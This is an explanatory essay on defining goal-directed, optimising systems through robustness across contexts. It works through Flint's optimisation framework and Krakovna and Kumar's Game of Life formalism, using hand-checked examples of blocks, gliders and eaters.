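# Defining goal-directedness in simple deterministic systems by robustness across contexts

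## What is an optimising system, and why look for one in the Game of Life?

People call an animal, a machine or a person goal-directed when they explain its behaviour by the outcome that the behaviour tends to bring about, e.g. when they say that a dog is walking round the fence to get at its bowl. In a deterministic system, the present state and a fixed rule determine everything that happens afterwards. The same thing can be both goal-directed and deterministic, but it is not obvious how. A full description of a deterministic system consists of its state and its rule, with no separate entry for agents or goals. Anyone who wants to find goals in such a system therefore has to define them in terms of states and rules.

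One proposal is to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone, by placing part of a system in many different surroundings and checking whether the same outcome follows in all of them. Krakovna and Kumar defined this idea precisely for a simple grid world in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Their motivation is AI safety, because they regard agency as a core source of risk from AI systems, but their definition is not specific to AI. They started from Alex Flint's informal essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), in which Flint asks what a computer program that solves an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people building a house.

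### States, trajectories and basins

A deterministic discrete system consists of a set of states and a rule F. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and F assigns each state s exactly one next state, F(s). Applying F repeatedly gives the trajectory of s, which is the sequence s, F(s), F(F(s)) and so on. Time moves in whole steps, and two runs from the same state are always identical because chance plays no part.

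If the number of states is finite, every trajectory eventually returns to a state it has already visited. Since each state has only one successor, the trajectory then repeats what followed the first visit. Every trajectory therefore ends in a loop, which may be a single state that the rule leaves unchanged (a fixed point) or a longer cycle. These loops are the system's attractors, at least when other states lead into them, and an attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states whose trajectories end in it.

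Two toy rules on the numbers 0 to 9 show how attraction depends on the rule. Under "halve and round down", 9 goes to 4, then 2, then 1, then 0, and stays there. The attractor is 0, and its basin contains all ten numbers. Under "add one, and go from 9 back to 0", all ten numbers lie on one loop, and none of them attracts the others. Attraction requires trajectories to merge, which happens when different states have the same successor, as when 8 and 9 both go to 4 under the first rule.

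The word "basin" also has a looser use, which matters more for goals. Any set of states can be a target, whether or not it forms a loop, and the target's basin is the set of all starting states from which the system reaches the target.

### The Game of Life and its objects

A cellular automaton is a deterministic, discrete system spread out in space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, four things define one: a grid of identical cells, a finite set of states a cell can be in, a neighbourhood for each cell, and a rule that determines each cell's next state using only the present states in its neighbourhood.

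The Game of Life, or simply Life, is the best-known example. The British mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970. It has no players. Its grid is an infinite plane of squares, each cell is either alive or dead, and the neighbours of a cell are the eight cells that touch it at a side or a corner. To get from one step to the next, count the live neighbours of every cell and apply the following to all cells at once:

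- With exactly three live neighbours, a cell is alive at the next step, whatever it was before.
- With exactly two, it stays as it is.
- With any other number, it is dead at the next step.

This is the form that Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, two physicists, use for their simulations. Other accounts speak of birth, survival, loneliness and overcrowding, which comes to the same thing. A state of Life is a full list of which cells are alive. A pattern is an arrangement of live and dead cells, and a few patterns recur so often that they have names. Here are four of them, with O for a live cell:

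```
block     blinker     glider     eater

OO        OOO         .O.        OO..
OO                    ..O        O.O.
                      OOO        ..O.
                                 ..OO
```

In the block, each live cell has three live neighbours and so survives, while no dead cell around it has more than two, so none of them comes alive. The block therefore never changes, which makes it a still life. In the blinker, the two end cells of the horizontal bar have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive. The bar becomes vertical, and one step later it is horizontal again, so the blinker is an oscillator with a period of two steps.

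The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. It is the smallest of the patterns that travel, which are called spaceships. On an otherwise empty board, it keeps moving indefinitely.

The eater is a still life of seven cells that is unusually good at surviving collisions. According to *Eater 1* on LifeWiki, a reference work maintained by Life enthusiasts, Bill Gosper noticed late in 1971 that a glider disappears when it hits the eater from a suitable direction, and that the eater regains its shape four steps after the hit. Gosper had already led the team that found the first glider gun, a pattern that works like an oscillator but also sends out a new glider at regular intervals, every 30 steps in the original. Guns answered Conway's question of whether a finite pattern could keep adding live cells forever. They also show that a trajectory on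 an infinite board need not end in a loop.

Enthusiasts call a random starting pattern "soup" and whatever it leaves behind "ash". Cornu and Hilhorst filled square boards at random, with 30% of the cells alive, and joined opposite edges so that the board had no border. Such a board can take thousands of steps to enter a cycle. By then it contains only small separate objects, nearly all of them still or blinking with period two, and most belong to a dozen or so types. The share of live cells settles at 2.872% on large boards. LifeWiki's *Soup* gives about the same figure for any starting density between 25% and 50%.

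From 2009 to 2011, Nathaniel Johnston ran a volunteer census of the objects produced by some 6.4 billion random soups of 20 by 20 cells. LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* reports that blocks made up 34% of the still lifes and oscillators, blinkers 31%, and beehives (a six-cell still life) 18%. The eater was the sixteenth most common, at about one object in 5,800. Gliders made up 99.8% of the spaceships.

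So random boards converge statistically on a narrow, recognisable kind of outcome, but few people would say that they are trying to. A definition of "pursuing a goal" in Life should therefore require more than settling down.

### Flint's definition and the square root of two

Flint introduces his idea with a program that computes the square root of two by finding the value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This expression is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise, so minimising it gives the square root. The program uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope at the current estimate and moves the estimate a little way downhill. At each step, it subtracts one thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from the estimate. From a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After roughly 1,300 steps, the slope is nearly zero and the program stops at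 1.41421356.

Suppose someone interrupts the program halfway through with a debugger, a tool for inspecting and altering a program while it runs, and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to the square root of two. The interference changes every later intermediate value and perhaps the number of steps, but not the answer. Flint points out that this is odd for software. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using in the middle of a loop, the server will probably crash or return rubbish.

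Flint's claim is somewhat too broad. It counts every number that the computer can represent as a possible starting point, but (x² − 2)² has a second minimum at minus the square root of two, and its slope is also zero at x = 0. If the intruder types in −3, the program converges on the negative root. If he types in 0, it stops at once and reports 0. If he types in 23, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the estimate grows without limit. With the step size in Flint's code, positive values up to about 15.8 lead to the positive root unless they are vanishingly small. Flint says the answers would agree to the last bit after full convergence, but the code stops a little early, so they agree only to about a billionth. The example still has a basin of attraction, and the basin has edges, as Flint holds that every basin does.

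Under his general definition, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations, starting from any configuration in a larger set called the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same targets despite perturbations. "Configuration" is his word for a state, and a perturbation is any disturbance of the state along the way. For the program, the target is the computer with the right number in the right place in memory, and the perturbation is the intruder's typing.

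The house is the same thing on a larger scale. If we seal a building crew in a chamber with food, lighting, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work, the contents of the chamber will tend towards a state containing a house that matches the blueprint. The crew will rebuild a wall that is knocked down overnight, but scrambling the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough would leave no crew to make repairs.

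The optimising system in this example is the whole chamber. Flint does not start by dividing the world into something that optimises and something that is optimised. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimisation by how unlikely it was that an outcome ranking high in some agent's preferences would arise by itself, which requires an agent with preferences. Because Flint's definition requires only a system, a target set and a basin, it is easy to apply to worlds in which one is still trying to find agents.

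### Balls, satellites and billiards

A ball in a valley is the simplest physical case of an optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed along the way. It is robust to changes in position and speed, but not to every change, since it would stay where it was if you turned it into a cube.

Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom leaves the target and the range of starting positions unchanged, but the system can now cope with obstacles that gravity cannot overcome. If there is a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, with the ball alone near the weak end and the ball with its robot further along. The robot also makes the system vulnerable to tiny changes of a kind that hardly ever matter to a ball on its own. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may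 disable it, or may reverse a sign in its program so that it carries the ball to the highest point in the valley.

A satellite in orbit does not qualify, on Flint's account. Nudge it and it moves into a slightly different orbit and remains there, with no tendency to go back to the old one. Its behaviour is as orderly as one could wish, but it resembles the toy rule that adds one and returns from 9 to 0: every state leads on to another and nothing pulls the strays in. (Later in the essay Flint offers the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a kind of attractor. That looks like a slip, as a limit cycle draws in nearby trajectories and an ideal orbit does not.)

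A billiard table fails for a different reason. The balls come to rest, but if you move one while they are still bouncing, they will come to rest somewhere else. Flint finds no target that the table reaches despite such interference.

This last verdict depends on what we count as a target. If the target is a particular final arrangement of the balls, Flint is right. If it is "all balls at rest, wherever they lie", then friction takes the table there from any start and after any nudge, and such states are a tiny fraction of all the combinations of positions and speeds. Similarly, thin air slows a real satellite in low orbit until it comes down, so "wreckage on the ground" is a target that it reaches from a wide range of orbits. Flint's definition does not specify which sets of states count as targets, and much of the later argument depends on that choice.

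Since the difference is one of degree, Flint proposes three measures for comparing optimising systems:

- Robustness: along how many dimensions, and by how much, can you disturb the system without ending its tendency to reach the target?
- Duality: how clearly does the system divide into a part that does the optimising and a part that undergoes it, as a robot and the vase it carries do, and a growing tree does not?
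- Retargetability: can a very small change turn the system into one that heads for a different target, as with a robot that has a new destination in its memory?

Krakovna and Kumar take up robustness and retargetability. They find duality hard to tell apart from retargetability and leave it aside.

### Is this just an attractor?

Flint acknowledges that an optimising system is what dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, calls a system with one or more attractors. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues in a review of the essay that the definition is that of an attractor. She considers its closing words about perturbations redundant, because the system must keep tending towards the target as long as a perturbation does not push it out of its basin. Flint had also wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge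 along some dimensions but not others, and Kosoy replies that this is entirely standard.

The argument about redundancy starts from the definition of a basin as the set of all states from which the system reaches the target. Suppose a disturbance moves the system to some state y. A deterministic system has no memory apart from its state, so it continues from y exactly as if it had started there. It therefore reaches the target if and only if y is in the basin. In the square-root program, for example, overwriting the estimate with 3 at the five-hundredth step has the same effect as starting from 3.

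Kosoy's conclusion seems right for a closed system with a complete description, and Flint's systems are meant to be closed. But the clause adds a requirement when disturbances come from outside what the state describes. Suppose a model of the ball in the valley records only the ball's position and speed. The basin is then a set of positions and speeds, which doesn't determine whether the ball would still reach the bottom if somebody flattened one side of it or dug a trench across the valley. Saying that it would is a separate claim. We could restore Kosoy's conclusion by adding to the state the ball's shape, the valley's outline and eventually the person who changes them, but that would be a different and much larger model.

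Repeated disturbances can also keep a system from reaching its target, even if none of them pushes it out of the basin. If the intruder resets the estimate to 3 every ten steps, the program stays in the basin of the square root of two but never reaches that value. "Despite perturbations" has to mean perturbations that stop, or that leave enough time between them for recovery. Kosoy's argument applies to the period after the last disturbance.

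In Life, a disturbance can be built into the starting state. To damage a pattern at step 100, one can place a glider on the starting board at a distance and on a course that make it hit the pattern at that step. Krakovna and Kumar call this an embedded perturbation. The rules of Life produce it from the starting state, without outside intervention. An external perturbation is one that somebody makes by changing the system while it is running.

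Embedded perturbations cannot reproduce all external ones. In the comments under the post, one of the two grants that there are probably exceptions, and the theory of cellular automata supports this. In the early 1960s Edward Moore and John Myhill worked out when an automaton has patterns that can occur only in a starting state, because no earlier state leads to them. These patterns are called Gardens of Eden, and Life has them. An external perturbation could write one onto the board at step 100, but no starting state could produce one there.

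### From valleys to grids

Balls and valleys are easier to picture than Life, but Life appeals to Krakovna and Kumar mainly because it makes no distinction between agents and their surroundings. Both consist of the same cells under the same rule, and the observer draws any boundary between them. Most practical work on AI sets this boundary in advance. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the designer specifies what the agent can observe and which actions it can take, and everything else is environment. Krakovna and Kumar expect that nobody will be able to enforce such a boundary on highly capable systems in general, and that agents may arise in systems where nobody planned for one. They want definitions that work for "embedded agency", where no such boundary exists.

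Life also has practical advantages. The starting state determines the whole trajectory, so one can check a claim about a particular pattern on a particular board by running it, or with paper and pencil if the pattern is small. Patterns do not wear out, so one can judge a block on an empty board without assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. Flint suggests doing one or the other for a sealed chamber, because its contents will eventually run out of power and decay.

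Krakovna and Kumar begin by matching four of Flint's examples with Life patterns:

| Pattern in Life | Counterpart in Flint's essay | Does it count as an optimising system? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Cap on a bottle | No |
| Glider | Orbiting satellite | No |
| Eater | Ball rolling in a valley | Yes |
| "Mobile eater" (hypothetical) | The same ball, helped by a robot | Yes |

The bottle cap stands for things that only keep matters as they are, in this case water inside a bottle. The block also stays put, has no effect beyond its own existence, and is easy to destroy. LifeWiki's *Block* confirms that one glider can destroy it. Even a single live cell is enough if it is placed against one of the block's sides on an otherwise empty board. The five live cells become a different five, then three, then two, and at the fourth step the board is empty.

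However, the block does recover from losing any one of its four cells. Each of the other three still has two live neighbours and survives, while the empty corner has three and comes back to life, so the block is whole again after one step. It therefore has a basin, and the "No" in the table is a judgement that the basin is too small and the outcome too modest to be of interest. At this stage the pairings are only analogies, which is how Krakovna and Kumar present them.

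Like the satellite, a glider can be knocked onto a new course by a collision and has no way of returning to the old one. If the board starts with an eater and an approaching glider, only the eater remains after the collision. The final state is the same whether the glider starts nearer or further away, much as the ball ends at the bottom of the valley from many points on the slope, but the glider has to arrive along a suitable line. Nobody has built a mobile eater, which would search for other patterns to consume and so clear boards on which a stationary eater has no effect.

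Each "Yes" or "No" depends on a claim about what the pattern would do in other surroundings. Such claims are harder to make sense of in Life than for a ball. People know that moving a ball to the opposite slope means moving the ball and leaving the grass where it is. A Life board has only a starting state, and every starting state has exactly one future. Putting an eater "in a different place" means specifying another starting state, and the rule of Life doesn't determine how to do that. It doesn't even determine which cells make up the pattern. For example, four steps after the start, a glider occupies five cells, only one of which was among the original five.

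Whether a pattern lasts can depend on which cells you copy when you move it. Suppose a board is empty except for one live cell, and you put a block right next to that cell. If you copy only the block's four live cells, the stray cell remains and the block is gone in four steps. If you also copy the ring of dead cells around the block, the copy overwrites the stray cell and the block lasts for ever. Krakovna and Kumar therefore first define an operation, which they call instantiation, that puts a pattern into its surroundings and specifies exactly which cells the pattern overwrites.

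## When does a pattern achieve a property across a set of contexts?

Krakovna and Kumar build their definition only from patterns and sets of patterns. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a pattern p is a function from ℤ×ℤ to {true, false}, where ℤ×ℤ is the set of all integer pairs, each pair is the address of a cell on the infinite grid, and true means alive and false means dead. A pattern is therefore the same kind of object as a state. Strictly speaking, a block is a whole board with four live cells in one place and dead cells everywhere else.

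The candidate agent is a pattern p with finitely many live cells. Its surroundings are a second pattern c, called the context, which may have infinitely many live cells.

### Putting a pattern into a context

Since p and c are both whole boards, combining them requires a rule for which one prevails in which cell. The mask m is a third pattern that works like a stencil. The instantiation of p in c is the state

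c(p) = (p ∧ m) ∨ (c ∧ ¬m)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words: wherever the mask is true, copy the cell from p, and everywhere else copy it from c. Whatever c had under the mask is gone.

By default, m consists of the live cells of p and every cell that touches one of them at a side or corner. For a block, this is a four-by-four square with the block in the middle. For the eater, it is an irregular area of 28 cells, seven of them alive. The border cells are dead, so nothing touches the pattern at the start.

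The mask deletes cells regardless of what pattern they belong to. Suppose the context contains a vertical blinker directly above the place where the block will go, so that its lowest cell would touch the block. The default mask deletes that cell and leaves the other two, which turn the block into a beehive within two steps. A set of contexts described as "boards with one blinker" may therefore produce some starting states that contain no blinker.

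Once instantiation is defined, we can determine what a pattern p would do in another context c by forming c(p) and applying the rule. Krakovna and Kumar expect the same approach to work in any deterministic discrete system that has an operation for combining two states into a third. Flint's square-root program would be an easy case. The pattern p is the program code, the mask covers the memory that holds the code, and the contexts differ in the number stored as the current estimate.

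### Properties, robustness and basins

A property P is a set of states. "The board is empty" is a property with one member, and "there is a glider somewhere on the board" is a property with infinitely many. With Fⁿ for n steps of the rule, two relations between the trajectory of c(p) and P matter here:

- The trajectory achieves P if Fⁿ(c(p)) is in P for at least one n, where n may be zero.
- The trajectory fixes P if there is some step from which onwards every state is in P.

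A pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if the trajectory of c(p) achieves P for every c in C.

A pattern that is robust for P within C remains robust if we add states to P or remove contexts from C, since either change makes the requirement easier to meet. Krakovna and Kumar therefore say that a system looks more like an optimising system the larger C is and the more restrictive P is. The requirement is all or nothing. If p fails in one context out of a million, it is not robust within that set, just as if it had failed in all of them. We can give partial credit only by choosing a smaller C.

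For a given p and P, there is always a largest set of contexts within which p is robust, which Krakovna and Kumar call the basin of attraction. It is easy to see why it exists. The definition tests each context separately, so the basin is simply the set of all contexts that pass:

B(p, P) = {c : the trajectory of c(p) achieves P}

B(p, P) is a set of contexts for a fixed pattern, whereas the basin of a target in dynamical systems theory is a set of complete starting states. A context c belongs to B(p, P) exactly when the state c(p) belongs to the ordinary basin of P. The two sets aren't the same size, though, because contexts that differ only under the mask give the same starting state. For a block, the mask covers 16 cells, so each starting state c(p) corresponds to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 contexts. Anyone who measures a basin by counting contexts should first decide whether to count these separately.

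A large basin can be worthless, because Krakovna and Kumar point out that for any pattern p there is a property whose basin contains every context simply because the starting state already has that property. For example, "the live cells of p are alive" is true at step zero once p is instantiated, whatever happens at step one.

### A block and one stray cell

This example is not from Krakovna and Kumar's post, but it is small enough to check on squared paper. Let p be a block, and let C₁ be the set of all contexts with exactly one live cell, anywhere on the board. The mask is the default.

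If the stray cell lies under the block or touches it, as it does in 16 positions, the mask erases it and the block is alone from the start. If two or more empty cells separate the stray cell from the block, the stray cell has no live neighbours and dies at the first step. No dead cell has enough live neighbours to come alive, so the block is alone after one step.

That leaves the 20 positions with exactly one empty cell in between, which form a ring around the mask. In this map, O marks the block, the dots mark the rest of the mask, and each letter shows what happens if the stray cell starts there:

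```
S E H H E S
E . . . . E
H . O O . H
H . O O . H
E . . . . E
S E H H E S

S = the block survives alone
H = the block becomes a beehive
E = the board ends up empty
```

When the stray cell is at one of the four corners of the ring (S), it and the block share only one neighbour, the dead cell at the corner of the mask. That cell has two live neighbours, the stray cell and the nearest cell of the block, but needs three to come alive. So no cell comes alive, the stray cell dies, and only the block remains after one step.

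If the stray cell is directly opposite one of the block's cells (H), say above the left-hand one, the two dead cells on top of the block each have three live neighbours: the stray and the two upper cells of the block. Both come alive while the stray dies, which makes a solid rectangle two cells wide and three high. At the next step, the two cells in the middle row die of overcrowding and a cell comes alive on each side of them, forming a beehive, which never changes. By symmetry, this happens for eight positions of the stray cell.

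The other eight positions (E) lie next to the corners of the ring. In one of them, the stray cell is one place to the left of its position in the previous case, diagonally above the block with a gap of one row. Only one of the dead cells on top of the block now has three live neighbours. After one step, the board contains the block and a single cell against its side. We have already seen that this arrangement dies out in four steps, so the board is empty after five.

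So the block fails to survive at 16 positions out of infinitely many. What this says about robustness depends on the property:

| Property | Single-cell contexts in which the block achieves it |
|---|---|
| Only the block is alive, in its original place | All except the 16 marked H or E |
| Nothing on the board changes any more | All |
| The board is empty | Only the eight marked E |
| The block's four cells are alive | All, at step zero |

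Under the definition, the block is robust for {p} within C₁ minus those 16 contexts, but not within all of C₁. It is robust within all of C₁ for the set of states that the rule leaves unchanged, which includes blocks, beehives and the empty board. The third row is correct, though it sounds strange to call the block robust, within those eight contexts, for a board on which it no longer exists.

These results also depend on the mask. If the mask covers only the block's four live cells, it no longer erases a stray cell that touches the block. A stray cell at any of the four diagonal positions turns the block into a boat, a still life of five cells, after one step. A stray cell at any of the eight positions along the sides leads to an empty board after four steps. The block then fails at 28 positions instead of 16. If we widen the border to two cells, the mask erases the whole ring and the block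 survives in every single-cell context.

| Mask | Positions at which the mask erases the stray cell | Positions at which the block is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The four live cells only | 4 | 28 |
| One-cell border (default) | 16 | 16 |
| Two-cell border | 36 | 0 |

The block and the rule of Life are the same in each row. A wider mask gives the pattern more cleared space at the start, and under the definition this benefit counts as the pattern's own robustness. Claims about robustness are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of mask.

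### The eater and its one lane

The eater is Krakovna and Kumar's main example of a pattern that deals with a disturbance instead of merely escaping it. They first claimed that it was robust for {p}, a board containing only the eater, in any context that contained only spaceships travelling towards it, and that these contexts were its basin. A reader objected to both claims in the comments under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. He thought the eater could absorb only gliders, and only along a specific diagonal, perhaps in a specific phase (one of the four shapes a glider goes through). The basin also had to be larger, because a great many patterns die out without ever touching the eater. Krakovna and Kumar replaced "spaceships" with "gliders" and now say only that the basin includes the contexts with gliders.

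One successful collision can be followed by hand. The diagram below is adapted from the Life Lexicon, a dictionary of Life terms. It shows an eater upside down compared with the one in the earlier table of patterns, and a glider approaching from the lower left:

```
......OO
......O.
....O.O.
....OO..
........
OOO.....
..O.....
.O......
```

No cell of the glider touches the eater, so the default mask leaves the glider whole. For two steps, the glider moves as it would on an empty board. At the third step, two extra cells come alive between the glider and the eater. At the fourth, overcrowding kills most of the glider and one of the eater's seven cells. At the fifth, the eater's missing cell comes back, and only one live cell remains from the glider. That cell has no neighbours, so it dies at the sixth step and leaves the eater alone.

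A glider's starting phase doesn't matter if the glider is on the same path, or lane, as the one in the diagram and starts far enough from the eater. LifeWiki's *Lane* notes that moving a glider forward along its lane has the same effect as letting it run. A glider takes four steps to move one cell, so if we move the one in the diagram back by 25 cells, it will be exactly as shown after 100 steps, and the eater will be alone after 106. Any glider that starts further back on this lane passes through the same position, whatever its phase. The eater looks the same at every step, so the glider's arrival time doesn't matter either. But if the glider starts one cell further along the diagonal than in the diagram, the mask cuts off one of its five cells, and what reaches the eater is no longer a glider.

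According to LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects*, a single glider can hit an eater on 56 lanes, 12 or 16 from each of the four diagonal directions, and the eater eats it on only one of them. On about a dozen others, everything on the board dies. Most of the rest leave debris such as a block or a blinker, or start a long-running reaction. The wording that Krakovna and Kumar kept, "gliders travelling in the direction of the eater", is therefore still too broad unless it means gliders on that one lane. A larger still life known as eater2 can eat gliders on four adjacent lanes, according to the Life Lexicon.

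The eater can absorb some spaceships besides gliders, but not all of them. LifeWiki lists the lightweight and middleweight spaceships, which are larger than gliders, among the things it eats when they arrive in the right position.

Two of the 56 lanes show how irregular a basin can be. On each of them, the glider turns into a boat next to the eater, so the eater survives but is not alone. A second glider on the same lane can remove the boat, which is why LifeWiki says the eater can be considered an eater of glider pairs. The context with two gliders is then in the basin of {p}, but the context with only one is not. Under this definition, a pattern can therefore withstand a disturbance without withstanding every part of it.

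### Achieving and fixing

Krakovna and Kumar define robustness by achieving a property, and mention that they could have required fixing it instead. Every trajectory that fixes a property also achieves it, but a trajectory can achieve a property without fixing it. For example, a blinker that starts horizontal keeps returning to "the blinker is horizontal" and then leaving it.

The choice matters for the eater in a context with infinitely many gliders, which the definition allows. If the gliders are spaced 100 cells apart on the right lane, one arrives every 400 steps. The eater consumes each of them, but it is never alone, so the trajectory does not achieve {p}. The property "the eater's seven cells are alive" holds at the start, so the trajectory achieves this property, but it does not fix it, because one of the seven cells dies for a single step in each collision. Neither version of the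 definition, applied to either property, quite expresses the fact that the eater would keep repairing itself forever.

A property P is stable if F(q) is in P whenever q is in P. Achieving a stable property is equivalent to fixing it, because a trajectory that enters P never leaves. The set {p} is stable whenever p is a still life, and so is the set containing only the empty board. In the block example, three of the four properties in the table are stable. The exception is "the block's four cells are alive", which the block achieves in every single-cell context and fixes in all but 16 of them.

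Krakovna and Kumar add that any property can be made stable by including all the states its members lead to. This works well for the horizontal blinker, where it adds the vertical blinker and gives the property most people would have had in mind. But it can also produce a very different target. If we start with "the block's four cells are alive", we have to include the beehive and the empty board, since each follows from a block with a stray cell nearby. The new property is stable, but a trajectory can satisfy it forever without containing a block. So the equivalence is useful for targets that are already stable, but making other targets stable may change what the pattern is supposed to achieve.

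### Disturbances from inside the world and from outside

In Flint's examples, somebody interferes while the system is running. Krakovna and Kumar instead put all disturbances into the starting context, as embedded perturbations. The glider that starts 25 cells further back is one of these. C can contain one context for each arrival time, and more for combinations of gliders.

Krakovna and Kumar note that a different definition could allow external perturbations, but they do not develop one. Such a definition might require that for every c in C, every step n and every permitted change d, the trajectory starting from d(Fⁿ(c(p))) achieves P. For a still life, the existing definition can already cover some of these changes. Suppose a block is intact at step 100, with nothing in its border, and somebody alters the board anywhere outside its four-by-four square, producing a board y. Instantiating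 the block in y changes nothing, so y(p) = y, and the board then evolves as if the block had started in context y. The existing definition therefore covers this change if C includes y.

The default mask prevents changes to the pattern itself at the start. As we saw earlier, a block recovers from losing any one of its four cells. This is robustness in the everyday sense, but no context under this mask can represent it directly, because every instantiation begins with all four cells alive. Testing it would require surroundings that later remove exactly one cell and do no other harm.

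Writing a Garden of Eden onto the board mid-run has no embedded counterpart, as we saw, and even a pattern that can persist indefinitely may be impossible to produce. Salo and Törmä (2022) found a still life containing a finite pattern whose only predecessor is itself. If this pattern is on the board at step 100, it must have been in the same place at every earlier step. Suppose someone writes it over a block at step 100, changing at least one cell of the block's four-by-four square. A context could reproduce the result only if the pattern had been there from step zero, but the mask assigned those cells to the block.

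One commenter proposed handling such cases by enlarging the state to include the experimenter, so that every external perturbation becomes an embedded one. This works for the larger system, but that system no longer follows the rule of Life, and we would need a new instantiation operation for it. Within Life, robustness covers only disturbances that Life can produce. That is enough for a closed world, where no other disturbances can occur, but an engineer who wants to know whether he can safely edit a running system would need a definition that covers external perturbations.

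### What becomes of the pattern afterwards

Krakovna and Kumar's mask also does not follow a moving pattern such as a glider. One of them explained in the comments that it acts only at the moment of instantiation and is irrelevant afterwards. Once c(p) exists, it is an ordinary state with no record of which cells came from p and which from c. Finding the agent again later would require a reverse operation, an "un-instantiation", which they have not worked out.

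The property therefore has to cover any question about what happened to the agent. According to LifeWiki, a glider that hits a block along a certain lane shifts it by two cells in one direction and one in the other. Whether this collision counts as a success depends on P. If P is {p}, it counts as a failure, because the original cells are no longer all alive. If P is "there is one block on the board and nothing else", it counts as a success, but so would a collision that destroyed the block and happened to form a new one elsewhere from the debris. P can specify a final arrangement, but not whether that arrangement descends from p.

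The definition also doesn't identify which part of the board brought the result about. In the eater example, we could have called the glider the agent and the eater its context. The starting state and everything that follows would be the same, since neither mask touches the other pattern. The glider is therefore robust for "only the eater is alive" within the set that contains this one context. The two patterns differ when we vary the context. The board still ends up with only the eater alive if we keep the eater and move the glider back along its lane, but not if we keep the glider and move the eater one cell off the lane.

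## What stops every pattern from counting as goal-directed?

The current definition does very little to stop every pattern from counting as goal-directed. As we saw, a pattern immediately achieves any property that its starting states have. Requiring the trajectory to fix the property doesn't solve this. For any pattern p and set of contexts C, let S be the set of all states that occur on the trajectories from c(p), for every c in C. Each trajectory starts in S and never leaves it, so p fixes the property of being in S within C.

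*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), describes the same trick for a single run. One can always claim that the system was optimising for the exact outcome it reached. Similarly, any sequence of choices maximises some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). The researchers don't consider this a serious challenge, but they expect a good definition to deal with it.

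### The empty board and its stray cells

Krakovna and Kumar ran into a less contrived version of the problem. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* originally presented the empty board as an optimising system. The target was a single state, and one of the two explained in the comments that the basin contained the boards with no groups of more than three live cells. (Three is already too many, since three cells in a row are a blinker and three in an L become a block. Groups of one or two do die out if they are far enough apart.)

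A reader asked whether the block was also robust to added cells. Krakovna and Kumar then realised that every finite pattern is robust in this way, as long as the added cells are in empty parts of the board and die by themselves. They withdrew the example because a criterion that admits every finite pattern is "not very interesting".

The pattern need not even be stable. Let p be any finite pattern, perhaps one that explodes into debris, and add one live cell with at least two empty cells between it and p. The added cell dies at the first step and affects nothing else, so the board is then F(p), as if p had been alone. Every finite pattern p is therefore robust for {F(p)}, a property with one member, within an infinite set of contexts, regardless of how p behaves.

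Another reader thought the withdrawal unnecessary. He imagined people living on Earth while two planets 20 light-years away fall towards each other. This universe reaches the property "the planets have collided" from a broad range of starting states, whatever the people do. If the collision takes less than 20 years, no influence can pass between the two places before it happens, so we can analyse them as two independent systems. The same applies to an eater and a distant live cell that dies before the two come into causal contact. He thought this independence makes the combination uninteresting but gives no reason to deny that each part is an optimising system.

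In Life, we can check for contact directly. We run the pattern alone, run the context alone with the cells under the mask dead, and overlay the two boards at every step. If the result always matches the trajectory of c(p), neither part affected the other. It doesn't match for an eater and a glider aimed where the eater can absorb it, because the glider keeps moving forever when run alone but disappears in the trajectory of c(p). The eater's success therefore depends on contact.

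The block does much worse. In the contexts with a single live cell, the block fails to survive at 16 positions, and its success rate depends on how many harmless positions we count along with them:

| Positions of the stray cell that we count | Number | Block ends up alone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 window around the block | 10,000 | 9,984 | 99.84% |
| 20 × 20 window | 400 | 384 | 96% |
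| The mask and the ring around it | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| The ring only, where contact is possible | 20 | 4 | 20% |

We can't avoid the choice by counting all positions equally, because no probability distribution gives infinitely many positions the same weight. The ring is the most defensible choice because it leaves out the positions where the mask erases the stray cell and those where the cell is too far away to matter. But the block does nothing to cause even the ring's four successes. In each, the stray cell dies at the first step and the block stays put, just as each would have done alone. The block is lost at all 16 positions where the stray cell makes any difference.

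Counting only contexts with real contact would therefore remove the stray-cell cases and keep the eater. I think this is the right fix for those cases, though it doesn't help with targets that are trivial in themselves. Contact shows that two parts influenced each other, but we still need a property that determines which results count as success.

### How small is a small target?

Krakovna and Kumar want the property to be small and the context set to be large. They leave "size" undefined because they found several possible definitions, none of them clearly correct.

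The simplest measure is cardinality, the number of states in the property. On an infinite board, it rarely distinguishes one target from another. For example, "there is a glider somewhere" and "at least one cell is alive" both have infinitely many members, although the second is far easier to achieve. A property with only one member can also be trivial, as {F(p)} shows.

Another candidate measure of restrictiveness is the average size of the patterns in the property, measured by their live cells or by the smallest rectangle that contains them. The eater has seven live cells in a four-by-four square, so {eater} has size 7 by the first measure and 16 by the second. Adding the empty board to the property makes the target easier to hit but lowers its size to 3.5 or 8, which a measure of restrictiveness shouldn't do.

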